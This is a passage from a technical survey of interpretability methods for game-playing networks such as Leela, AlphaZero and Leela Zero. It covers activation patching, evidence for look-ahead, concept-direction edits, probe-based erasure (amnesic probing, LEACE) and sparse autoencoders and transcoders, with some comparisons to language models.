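Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In 112 puzzles, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another; in 123 puzzles, all three land on different squares. L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles, where patching it reduced the log-odds by 0.73, but it mattered less in the other three-move types. Type 111 puzzles depended more on two heads in layer 11. For types 122 and 123, no single head stood out.

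The fifth move's square also had an effect in most types of longer puzzle. The effect was strong in type 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. This matches the ordering for the third move, where a future move's square matters most when the two moves before it landed on the same square, as in a capture and recapture. L12H12 also seems to carry information from the fifth move's square when the moves follow this arrangement. This is some evidence that the network reuses a mechanism, since the same head responds to the same arrangement at different points in the line. In some types, such as 12334, the head did not behave as Cruz's hypothesis predicts.

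The headline claim is that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead. The evidence is strong for the third move and decent for the fifth in some types of puzzle, but the seventh looks close to the limit of what the method can detect. The seventh move is the player's fourth, counting the one about to be played. Patching its square had a small effect, and the probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network. These results come from 2,200 puzzles chosen with looser filters.

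By contrast, patching the squares of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, even though probes could predict those squares with high accuracy. Leela may not use this information, or it may hold it in several places, in which case patching corrupted vectors into the clean run would not detect its use. Patching clean vectors into the corrupted run would help distinguish these explanations.

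Cruz looked for something closer to search in the 609 puzzles where Leela splits its probability between two lines. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the log-odds of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternative lines.

The patching results suggest that Leela processes two lines at once. They are weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to one. If a patch lowers the score of one move, the log-odds of its rival rise automatically, even if the network computed the two scores separately. Cruz's own ablations also weaken the case for comparison, since L12H12 appeared to handle each line independently, with little exchange between them. The samples are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles of each type.

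### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

The main objection to Jenner and colleagues' results came from a commenter on the post presenting them. A network might match elaborate patterns that span several moves instead of looking ahead. For example, it could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, a rook can reach the h-file and no enemy piece guards h4. A network that relied on this pattern would also need information about h4, so corrupting that square would hurt its play too. Unfamiliar positions would distinguish pattern matching from looking ahead, because only a network that looks ahead could work out a combination unlike any in its training.

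The critic later tried to test this with composed chess problems, which are deliberately unlike positions from games. After filtering, 1,895 problems with a single winning move remained. Leela's policy network found the first move in just over half of them. If Leela had calculated the wins, we would expect it to solve fewer of the longer mates, and its value head to give a high chance of winning once the network had found the right move. But Leela solved the longer mates more often. The value head gave around a 40% chance of winning for the mates Leela solved, whatever their length, and around 30% for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the predicted chance fell to roughly zero even when Leela chose the right move.

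This is good evidence that in most of these problems Leela had not worked out the win, but its bearing on the patching results is less clear. Jenner replied that a network can often guess the first move of a composed problem because the move looks natural. The filter with the weak network removes many positions where such a guess would work from the look-ahead dataset, but the critic's dataset had no such filter. The critic's conclusion was also fairly modest, since the data allow for a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps.

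In an appendix to the published version of the look-ahead paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments with the value head, measuring the log-odds of winning instead of the log-odds of the best move. The results were similar. The third move's square again mattered in the middle layers, and intervening on L12H12 lowered the log-odds of winning by 0.49. These results are hard to explain if Leela merely guessed a natural-looking first move in these puzzles, because its estimate of winning would then have no particular reason to depend on where the third move lands. An elaborate multi-move pattern could still explain them, because it could feed both heads.

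It therefore matters more how general the machinery is than whether it exists. Some heads follow the moves of a particular piece, and one responds to the same arrangement of captures at different depths, which suggests that Leela reuses these components across many positions. But L12H12 is most active in recaptures and checkmates. And when Cruz constructed puzzles with two different mates in two, a situation absent from the Lichess database, Leela sometimes chose neither, even in fairly simple positions, which is roughly what the critic would predict.

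Jenner and Cruz disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle of a spectrum from memorised patterns to a general algorithm, and reports that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions than in the selected puzzles. Cruz cannot say whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Sandmann and colleagues found the same mechanisms, with somewhat smaller effects, in puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

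The critic also proposed an experiment that could be more conclusive. It would train a network to predict both moves and forced mates, but remove one tactical motif from the mate-prediction data only. A network that looks ahead should still recognise mates that use the motif, because it can predict the moves and assess the final position, while one that matches patterns should fail. Jenner expected the result to depend on how broad the missing motif was and how much computation the two outputs shared, so it might still be hard to interpret.

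The patching data so far support the claim that, in tactical puzzles a weak network cannot solve, Leela computes something about the squares where later moves will land, and its choice of move depends on it. The data don't show that Leela plays out the moves and evaluates the resulting position.

### Ladders in the Go network Leela Zero

Patching also works on convolutional networks. In 2023, before the work on look-ahead in chess, it produced an unusually clear result in Leela Zero, an open-source Go network with 40 blocks of layers and 256 channels, each a grid with one number for each point on the board.

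The experiment concerned ladders, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, so that the stones form a staircase across the board. The chase normally ends with a capture at the edge, but the group escapes if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the way. Whether to start the chase therefore depends on a stone that may be far away.

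The dataset had 50 pairs of boards, with and without a breaker. The average log-probability of continuing the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker (a probability of 39.7%) and −3.375 with one (3.4%). The experiment copied activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it, and expressed the effect as a share of this gap:

share = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

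A share of 100% means that the patch has the same effect as placing the breaker on the board. Patching one channel, number 118, in the first five blocks changed only 1,805 numbers and gave a share of 79.9%. This lowers the log-probability to about −2.9 (a probability of 5.6%). The next best channel gave 15.7%.

This share is better than a raw reduction for judging whether a network uses a concept, because it compares the edit with the change on the board. The same figure for Leela's chess network would be useful.

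However, channel 118 does not represent ladders. When one of the attacker's stones was placed elsewhere, so that there was no ladder, the recommended moves changed completely, but the channel's activations looked almost the same. The channel apparently responds to a stone in a certain place relative to others, and later layers combine this with evidence that a ladder exists. Patching could not have revealed this, because every pair in the dataset contained a ladder. The main results also cover ladders running in only one direction, and each of the other directions appears to have a similar channel.

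### From important squares to concepts

As channel 118 illustrates, patching shows that some activations matter for the difference between two boards, but not which concept in those activations matters.

In Leela, patching one square replaces 768 numbers at once. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, patching h4 may change what the vector represents about whether the rook can get there, whether an enemy piece guards the square, whether the rook would give mate, and how good the whole combination is. The best move's log-odds fall if the later layers use any of these, so the fall doesn't show which one they use. Smaller patches, such as the output of one head, narrow the possibilities but can still change several of these at once.

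Patching is more informative when the two positions are well matched. In the pin example, positions A and B both have a knight on c6, but only A's is pinned. The input at c6 is the same in both, so the network must have computed any difference at c6 in later layers from the rest of the position. An experimenter could copy the c6 activation vector at one of those layers from B into the run on A and see whether the value output changes as much as it does when the board itself is changed from A to B. Positions C and D, which differ by the same pawn change but have no pin, would serve as the control.

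No published study seems to have used patching to test an evaluation concept such as king safety, mobility or space. The value-head experiments of Jenner and colleagues measure something close, but they use the same corrupted boards as the rest of the paper, which don't isolate a concept. Evaluation concepts also differ from future moves. A third move has a definite target square, which is an obvious place to look, whereas king safety depends on pawns, open lines and attackers all around the king. A network could spread king safety over a dozen squares. Each single-square patch might then have a small effect even though the concept as a whole had a large one. Patching groups of squares would be the natural remedy.

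Litman's ablations of Maia-3's 128 attention heads, run at player ratings from 700 to 2500, come closest to testing a named concept. The average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of each head's effect on a move's score, gives the typical depth of the computation. Between the lowest and highest ratings, this depth increased by 0.86 layers for knight forks, compared with 0.40 on matched boards where the same move only gave check and 0.34 where it only attacked the queen.

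A map of important layers can therefore depend on the network's settings, even with identical weights. The depth also increased for quiet moves and blunders, so the effect isn't specific to forks. Litman notes that the shift for the fork exceeds the other two combined, which would fit a fork computation that is more than the sum of its parts. That inference is shaky because the depth is an average, and the shifts of two components need not add up to the shift of the whole. The measure also ignores the sign of each effect, so a head that suppresses the fork counts the same as one that supports it.

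## Editing activations along a concept direction

Patching a square replaces everything the network has computed about it. A narrower edit changes the activations only along a single direction meant to represent the concept. This tests the concept only if the direction does represent it, and there are several ways to choose the direction.

### Where the direction comes from

The weight vector *w* of a linear probe for "the knight is pinned" is the obvious candidate for that concept's direction at a given layer, because moving the activations *h* along *w* raises the probe's prediction fastest.

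The difference between class means needs no probe. The experimenter averages the activations over positions with a pinned knight, does the same for positions without one, and subtracts:

d = mean(h | pinned) − mean(h | not pinned)

A gradient starts from the output instead. The experimenter picks an output *y*, such as the value or the log-odds of a move, and computes how fast it changes with each activation, averaged over many positions:

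g = mean(∂y/∂h)

For small edits of a given length, moving along *g* raises the average output the most. The concept affects *g* only through the choice of positions and output. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) similarly fits an edit to the activations of a six-block Leela network, making the correct move more likely in puzzles about forks, pins or skewers (attacks through one piece on another behind it). An edit fitted to pin puzzles might help the network solve them without changing what it represents about pins, for example by favouring captures in general. One way to check this is to try the same edit on the fork and skewer puzzles.

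It also matters whether a direction covers one square or the whole board. In Leela, an experimenter can collect the vectors at the squares of pinned knights and get one direction of 768 numbers that can be applied wherever the knight stands. A direction for AlphaZero's whole board has 16,384 numbers, and a pin on c6 may involve quite different numbers from a pin on f3.

### Adding, erasing and setting a value

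The edits are easiest to write if *w* is divided by its length, so that it has length 1. The projection w · h then measures how far the activations extend along the direction. For example, if the activations are h = (2, 1, 0) and the direction is w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

| Edit | Formula | Result | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add α = 1 | h + αw | (2.6, 1.8, 0) | 3 |
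| Erase | h − (w · h)w | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 |
| Set to t = −1 | h + (t − w · h)w | (0.2, −1.4, 0) | −1 |

All three edits leave the perpendicular part of *h*, (0.8, −0.6, 0), unchanged. Adding (steering) shifts every position's projection by the same amount, so a position already far along the direction may end up beyond anything the network normally produces. Setting gives every position the same projection, regardless of its starting value.

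Erasing sets the projection to zero, which is often a poor choice. If the projection averages 5 in positions with a pin and 3 in positions without one, erasing lowers it well past the normal value for an unpinned knight. Subtracting the average activations first avoids some of this, but activations with no information about pins still correspond to no possible board, because a knight is either pinned or not. Setting the projection to 3 is closer to the definition of use, which compares the edit with a real change on the board.

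### Why a good probe can give a bad edit

A probe's weights are optimised for prediction, and that often means cancelling out interference. Consider a layer with only two activations:

h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n

Here *c* is 1 if the knight is pinned and 0 otherwise, and *n* is an unrelated quantity that varies between positions. A probe can recover *c* perfectly by computing h₁ − h₂, so its direction is (1, −1). But pinning the knight on the board changes only *c*, which moves the activations along (1, 0).

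The experimenter adds (0.5, −0.5) to (h₁, h₂) to raise the probe's prediction by 1 along the probe's direction. Suppose that the later layers depend on h₁ + h₂. Pinning the knight on the board raises this sum by 1, but the edit doesn't change it. The experiment therefore finds no effect, even though the probe is perfect and the network responds to pins.

The difference between class means gives the right direction here, (1, 0), as long as *n* has the same average in both classes. If pins are more common in open positions and *n* reflects openness, an edit along the difference changes openness as well as the pin concept. This is another reason to match the positions carefully.

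For small edits, the change in output is approximately

Δy ≈ α(g · w)

where *g* is now the gradient at that position. A direction can therefore predict the concept very well and still have no effect, if it is perpendicular to *g*. An edit along *g* itself has the opposite problem, because it will change the output whether or not *g* has anything to do with the concept.

Two language-model studies suggest that this gap is often large. *Decodability is Not Causality* ranked activation components both by how closely they aligned with a truth probe's weights and by the gradient of the model's true-or-false answer. The top 100 of each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing components that ranked highly only for alignment shifted the probe's score by 24%. Removing those that ranked highly on both lists shifted it by only 5% but changed far more of the model's answers. The difference in answers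 is partly a result of the selection, since the second group was chosen for its gradient as well. But removing components chosen by alignment and activity, without using gradients, flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for alignment alone. Some of the gap therefore comes from judging a probe by its weights without checking which components are active.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which components of two small language models contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the predicted next word. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the components specific to a toxicity probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predicted words. Removing those specific to the prediction changed the word every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's components changed 25% of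 the words. The toxicity result shows that the score and the prediction can change independently, but it doesn't show that the model ignores toxicity, because there is no particular reason for the next word of a sentence to depend on whether the text is toxic.

Probe weights can still be useful for editing, as the penalised probe for birth years showed. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar tried them on a transformer trained on chess move sequences.

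### Amnesic probing

Erasure seems to be a direct test of whether a network uses a concept. It removes the concept from the network's activations and checks whether the network does worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, by removing six linguistic properties, one at a time, from its final activations.

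Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the concept along another. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Erase every direction that the probe uses, which projects the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the latest probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

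The control was to remove the same number of random directions. Before any directions were removed, BERT got about 94% of the words right in this experiment. Its accuracy was that high because the input included the word itself.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
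| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT seems to use parts of speech, since removing them does much more damage than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but BERT did slightly better without them. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 would destroy almost all the information in them.

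Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from erasing the property it detects. They tested only six properties, too few to rule out a correlation, but their result for phrase boundaries shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe detects accurately. That result depends on the setting, because when they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, somewhat more than random removal did.

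They also checked whether erasure had removed anything besides the property. They gave the correct labels back to the model, retrained the layers after the edit, and measured how far accuracy recovered. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech, but it reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the erasure had destroyed other information too.

### How erasure goes wrong

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such damage is a general problem. They prove that a probe can give weight to activations that merely correlate with the concept, even if other activations represent the concept perfectly and separately from everything else. The proof covers probes trained to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. If a correlated activation helps to separate the hardest examples, using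 it widens the margin, so the probe uses it even though accuracy is already 100% without it.

In the earlier example, suppose that the first number in h = (2, 1, 0) represents the pin and the second represents how strongly White attacks the knight. The ideal probe direction would be (1, 0, 0), but because pinned knights tend to be under attack, the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead. Erasing along it gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), which leaves 40% of the pin and reverses the sign of the attack. Another round of erasure could remove the rest of the pin, but only by reducing both numbers to zero, which would also remove all information about the attack.

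Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept. One classifier detected number words in a sentence, and the concept to erase was the sentence's length. Erasing length should not have affected this classifier, but repeated erasure eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Stopping early did not prevent the damage, because the first rounds had mixed information about length with information about number words. By the time accuracy began to fall, the classifier had come to depend on length. When length was fairly strongly correlated with the correct answer, changing a sentence's length at that point changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

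Removing sentence length from a model's activations may also remove correlated information about number words, so accuracy could drop even if the model doesn't use length. Amnesic probing would take that drop as evidence that it does, which is a serious objection to the basic method. Removing random directions for comparison doesn't help much, since they are unlikely to remove the correlated information. Giving the model the length labels back is a better safeguard, because length can't fully replace the lost information about number words, and so accuracy wouldn't fully recover.

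Editing did more damage when the concept correlated more strongly with the task. On one real dataset, about whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero correlation. Such correlations are easier to avoid in chess. Language researchers often can't change a concept in a text without changing much else, but a program can build thousands of chess positions in which pins are no more common when a knight is under attack than when it isn't.

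### Newer methods of erasure

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces the repeated probes with more economical methods. Mean projection erases the difference between class means. LEACE, a method from 2023, makes the smallest average change that removes all linear information about the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

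h′ = h − [r · (h − μ)]d, with r = Σ⁻¹d / (d · Σ⁻¹d)

where *μ* is the average of the activations, *d* the difference between class means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. So LEACE measures the concept along one direction, *r*, and removes it along another, *d*. In the example with h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n, it measures the pin as h₁ − h₂ and subtracts it from h₁ alone. That removes *c* and leaves *n* intact, which neither the probe direction nor the class means could do if used for both steps.

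*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE rescales the activations and then removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. The two classes then have the same mean, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. By contrast, amnesic probing removed 36 directions to erase information about whether a word starts a phrase.

Erasing one concept can still weaken others whose directions overlap with the erased one. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), ordinary erasure along a single direction leaves another concept's direction with √(1 − ρ²) of its length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This is 80% when ρ = 0.6 and 44% when ρ = 0.9. A different linear edit can preserve the other concept completely, but it has to amplify part of the activations, and the amplification grows without limit as the two directions approach each other.

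A null result after LEACE is also hard to interpret, because LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. The later layers of a chess network are non-linear, so they may recover the concept from what remains. Linear information may also remain within subgroups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found that a concept could be nearly unpredictable overall and still be predictable among examples with the same correct answer. In chess, a probe might no longer find pins across all positions but still find them among positions that White is winning. Non-linear erasure can remove more of the concept, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that the concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, so thorough erasure may also discard a lot of other information.

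Given all this, it is usually better to set a concept to a new value than to erase it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches in BERT. The task was to choose a singular or plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and ignore "keys". They scored each edit on two measures, both of which run from 0 to 1:

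- Completeness (*C*) is how closely the predictions of a separately trained probe match the intended new value, such as "plural" for the subject.
- Selectivity (*S*) is how little the edit changes the predictions of a probe for something else, here the number of the other noun.

They combined the two measures, C and S, into a reliability score, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either measure is low. At every layer, all the methods that set a new value for the concept were more reliable than all the methods that erased it. No method was reliable at every layer, and linear edits did better in later layers than in early and middle ones.

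The same checks would suit chess networks. After an edit from "pinned" to "not pinned", a new probe should detect no pin, while the outputs of probes for the attack on the knight and for the alignment of bishop and king should stay the same. These checks test only what probes can decode, so an edit could pass them without changing what the later layers use. However, Canby and colleagues found that more reliable edits also had more effect on BERT's output.

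### Amplifying strategic concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. They also edited AlphaZero's activations, but they report the results of these edits only for concepts that people had already labelled.

These came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles grouped by theme, with 100 positions for each. They used 14 themes, including open files, knight outposts and king activity. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a clearly worse one. They then looked for a vector *v* with

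v · h(better line) ≥ v · h(worse line)

at each step of the lines. Among the vectors that satisfy this, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

To amplify a concept, they replaced the activations with

h′ = (1 − α)h + αβ(‖h‖/‖v‖)v

where ‖h‖ is the length of *h*, and *α* and *β* control the strength. They then measured how often the policy's top move was one of the puzzle's solutions. Amplification could raise this share, and the improvement was largest for the vectors that best separated better lines from worse ones on positions not used to find them.

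This experiment intervenes on the network and tests a prediction about the direction of the effect, so it is stronger evidence than a probe. It still falls well short of showing that AlphaZero uses the named concepts, partly because the edit adds so little of the concept vector. Schut and colleagues settled on β = 0.01, so the added vector is only 1% as long as the part of *h* that the edit removes. The edit therefore mostly shrinks the activations, which can change the chosen move by itself because later layers add fixed constants. A run with the same shrinkage and no concept vector would separate the two effects. Adding more of the vector didn't help. In the policy head, the score they used to choose *β* fell from 59.4 at β = 0.01 to 40.3 at β = 2.

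The vectors may also represent something broader than the theme. Each one separates lines that AlphaZero rates highly from lines that it rates lower, and a direction for "this is going well" would do that for every theme. The dependence on vector quality is some evidence that the vector matters, but the better vectors are also paired with different puzzles. A simple test would be to amplify the open-file vector on the knight-outpost puzzles and vice versa. If both vectors helped equally on both sets, there would be no reason to label them by theme.

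To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues looked for vectors in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They kept a concept if training on example positions helped a weaker version of the network choose the same moves as AlphaZero on other examples, and if the vector fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles chosen with these vectors, studied AlphaZero's analysis, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose by between 6 and 42 percentage points, although each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles and there was no comparison group. The improvement suggests that the vectors pick out positions with something teachable in common. Testing whether AlphaZero's own choice of move depends on the vectors would require the same kind of edit used for the strategic themes.

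### The pin study

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports the most direct test of a single named concept. The concept is the absolute pin, in which the piece behind the pinned one is the king, and the network is the 270-million-parameter searchless transformer.

A linear probe on the trained network identified pins much better than the same kind of probe did on an untrained network or on bitboards (grids of zeros and ones that describe the board directly). It also did much better than a probe trained on random labels. So pins are decodable, and training made them easier to decode.

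The next step was to edit the activations along the pin direction, using the difference between the mean activations for positions with and without a pin. This clearly changed the network's value prediction. On their own, the probe and this edit would suggest that the network uses its representation of pins.

Two further comparisons made that conclusion much less secure. The first was with the placebo edit mentioned earlier, along a direction for the alignment of a king with a bishop, rook or queen. At the same magnitude, the placebo edit had a larger effect than the pin edit. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so overlap between them can't explain the larger effect.

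The network may still use pins. Alignments can matter too, since a piece between the king and an attacker may later move away or become pinned, so the network might reasonably give them more weight than pins. But the size of the pin edit's effect is no longer good evidence that the network uses pins in particular, because editing a neighbouring concept can have a larger effect. To find out whether it uses pins, an experimenter would need to know how much the value should change when a pin disappears from the board but the alignment stays, as in the earlier comparison between positions A and B.

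The other comparison was of the recommended move. The network predicts value by choosing between buckets, each covering a range of values, and the pin edit often moved the prediction into a different bucket. When the study scored each legal move separately, however, the recommended move rarely changed. These results are compatible because an edit that lowers the value of every move by a similar amount can move many predictions into different buckets without changing the ranking of the moves, and a small change is enough to move a prediction that is already near the edge of its bucket.

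An edit that removes a pin from the network's activations can succeed without changing the recommended move, because removing a pin from the board often leaves the best move the same. A fair test compares how often the edit changes the recommended move with how often removing the pin from the real board does.

The edit had the most effect at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. The same was true in a version of the network with 9 million parameters, so an experimenter who chose the layer by probe accuracy would have underestimated the edit's effect in both. The image models that count objects showed a similar mismatch.

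## Ablating and steering sparse features in Leela Chess Zero

The edits to AlphaZero's strategic themes and to pins both started from a concept that people had already named. If a network divides positions up differently, a test of the human concept can only give an unclear result. Sparse-feature methods instead start by searching the activations for directions without using labels. A researcher then works out what each direction represents, and removes or amplifies it to see whether the output changes.

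### Sparse autoencoders

These methods assume that a network represents many more properties than it has activations per square. It could do this by giving each property its own direction and using only a few of them at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that tries to recover those directions. It turns the activations *h* into a longer list of feature activations *f*, then rebuilds *h* from them:

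f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activations ĥ are a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

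*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes such an autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Each feature has one direction for reading (a row of W_e) and another for writing (a column of W_d), much as LEACE measures a concept along one direction and removes it along another. An experimenter steers feature *i* by clamping its activation f_i to a chosen value *c*, which amounts to adding (c − f_i)d_i to the network's activations, where d_i is the writing direction. Setting *c* to zero ablates the feature.

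Chess suits the method because a program can check many features against the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) scores autoencoders on known features such as "there is a knight on f3". Jiao and colleagues used autoencoder features to steer Maia-2.

An early study of Leela shows that finding features can establish little by itself. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on convolutional Leela networks. Each training example combined the activations for the current position with the activations for a later position, from either a strong or a weaker line of play. Extra terms in the training objective separated features shared by the two lines from features that distinguish them.

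The sorting did not work well. A classifier that used all the features to tell strong lines from weak ones had an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.578, where guessing would give about 0.5. The distinguishing features alone scored 0.566 and the shared ones 0.537, though the paper's text reverses this last comparison. Poupart hand-picked a few features that seemed to concern piece safety and threats by rooks, but also found features that responded mostly to the corner square a1 or to a single line of play. The paper contains no ablations. On the paper's web page, Poupart quotes reviewers who noted the lack of evidence that the features affect Leela's decisions, and promises an ablation study.

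### Transcoders and sparse attention

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not what the next layer does with them. A transcoder imitates a layer instead. It replaces the feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each square's vector separately. Given the layer's input *x*, it predicts the output:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

TopK keeps the *K* largest numbers and sets the others to zero, so training needs no separate penalty for sparsity. Each feature has an input direction that activates it and an output direction that it adds to the residual stream.

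Attention needs a different treatment because it moves information between squares. An ordinary attention head can do several unrelated jobs, and several heads can share one job. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, estimate that about 25% of the units they found in a language model were spread over more than one head. Their method replaces a few dozen heads with thousands of simple ones, each of which passes on a single number:

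z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_V · x_j)

Here A_ij is the attention weight that square *i* gives to square *j*, and w_V maps the vector at *j* to a single number. The head then adds z_i w_O to the vector at *i*, where w_O is its output direction. On each square, only the heads with the largest z_i stay active. Each term of the sum is one square's contribution, so if a head is active on h7, an experimenter can see how much of its activation came from a bishop on d3.

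Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of replacement for all 15 layers of Leela's BT4 network. Each layer has 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 sparse attention features. In each layer, 30 features of each kind are active per square, for a total of 57,600 feature activations per position.

To steer a feature, they change the residual stream from *h* to

h̃ = h + α a d

where *a* is the feature's current activation and *d* its output direction. With α = −1, this removes the feature's contribution. With α = −2, it subtracts the contribution twice, as if the feature were active by the same amount in reverse. Leela's original layers then do the rest of the computation, so the replacements' errors do not build up during the run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an alternative, which runs the replacement layers themselves and adds corrections that make them match the original network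 exactly on one input.

### What unsupervised features cost

The replacements are imperfect copies. In BT4, their error averages less than 0.3 times the average size of the output, and they explain more than 60% of the variance in every layer. The fit is worst for attention in the middle layers. If Leela represents a concept in the part that the features miss, steering those features will not reveal it.

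An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which uses TopK as Lin and colleagues' transcoders do, recovered 43%. A rare tactical motif could therefore be missing from the list of features even though Leela represents it.

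Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' weights at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, while fully trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a related problem in language models, where many transcoder features copy single neurons. These copies made up more than half of all feature activations in late layers. The remaining features varied more between training runs and poorly matched how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens in Leela. Three chess players rated BT4's features for consistency from 1 to 5, giving transcoder features an average of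 4.15, sparse attention features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. These ratings suggest that the features add something to the neurons, but they don't show that a second training run would find the same features.

### Labels, rules and effects

The labels come last. Lin and colleagues look at the squares where a feature is most active, propose a label, and write a rule that a program can check. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. Four of the features they checked are:

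| Layer and type | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, transcoder | the player's own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| 0, attention | square that an enemy rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 7, attention | square that the player's own bishop can reach | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| 13, transcoder | square where the player's queen or rook gives checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The pawn feature matches its concept very closely. The rook feature's low recall probably reflects feature splitting, in which several narrow features each cover part of one concept. Splitting complicates causal tests because ablating one narrow feature leaves the others in place, so it may have no effect even if the network uses the concept.

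Some labels are also more specific than the rules behind them. The rule for the checkmate feature requires only a check, and more than a third of the feature's activations don't meet even that. The written rule for the rook feature refers to an enemy knight, but its label refers to an enemy rook. This may be a mistake, but it affects one of the experiments below.

Lin and colleagues measure two kinds of effect, usually with α = −1. The effect of a feature on a move is the change in the move's probability:

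effect on move = P(move, edited) − P(move, unedited)

The effect of a feature on a later feature is the relative change in the later one's activation:

effect on feature = (a_edited − a_unedited) / a_unedited

For the case described below, they kept the 200 features with the largest influence on each move and connected two features if removing one changed the other by more than 10%. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway. The choice of α = −1 appears reasonable because, in 100 positions with ten random features in each, the probability of the top move changed almost linearly as α ranged from −2 to 2.

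Across a larger set of positions, the 100 most influential features for Leela's first-choice move overlapped little with the 100 for its second choice. The number of shared features divided by the number in either set averaged 7.05%, against 0.17% for random sets. Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than features for the other move. These averages describe how the computation is organised but don't test whether Leela uses any particular concept.

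### A mate in one that Leela underrates

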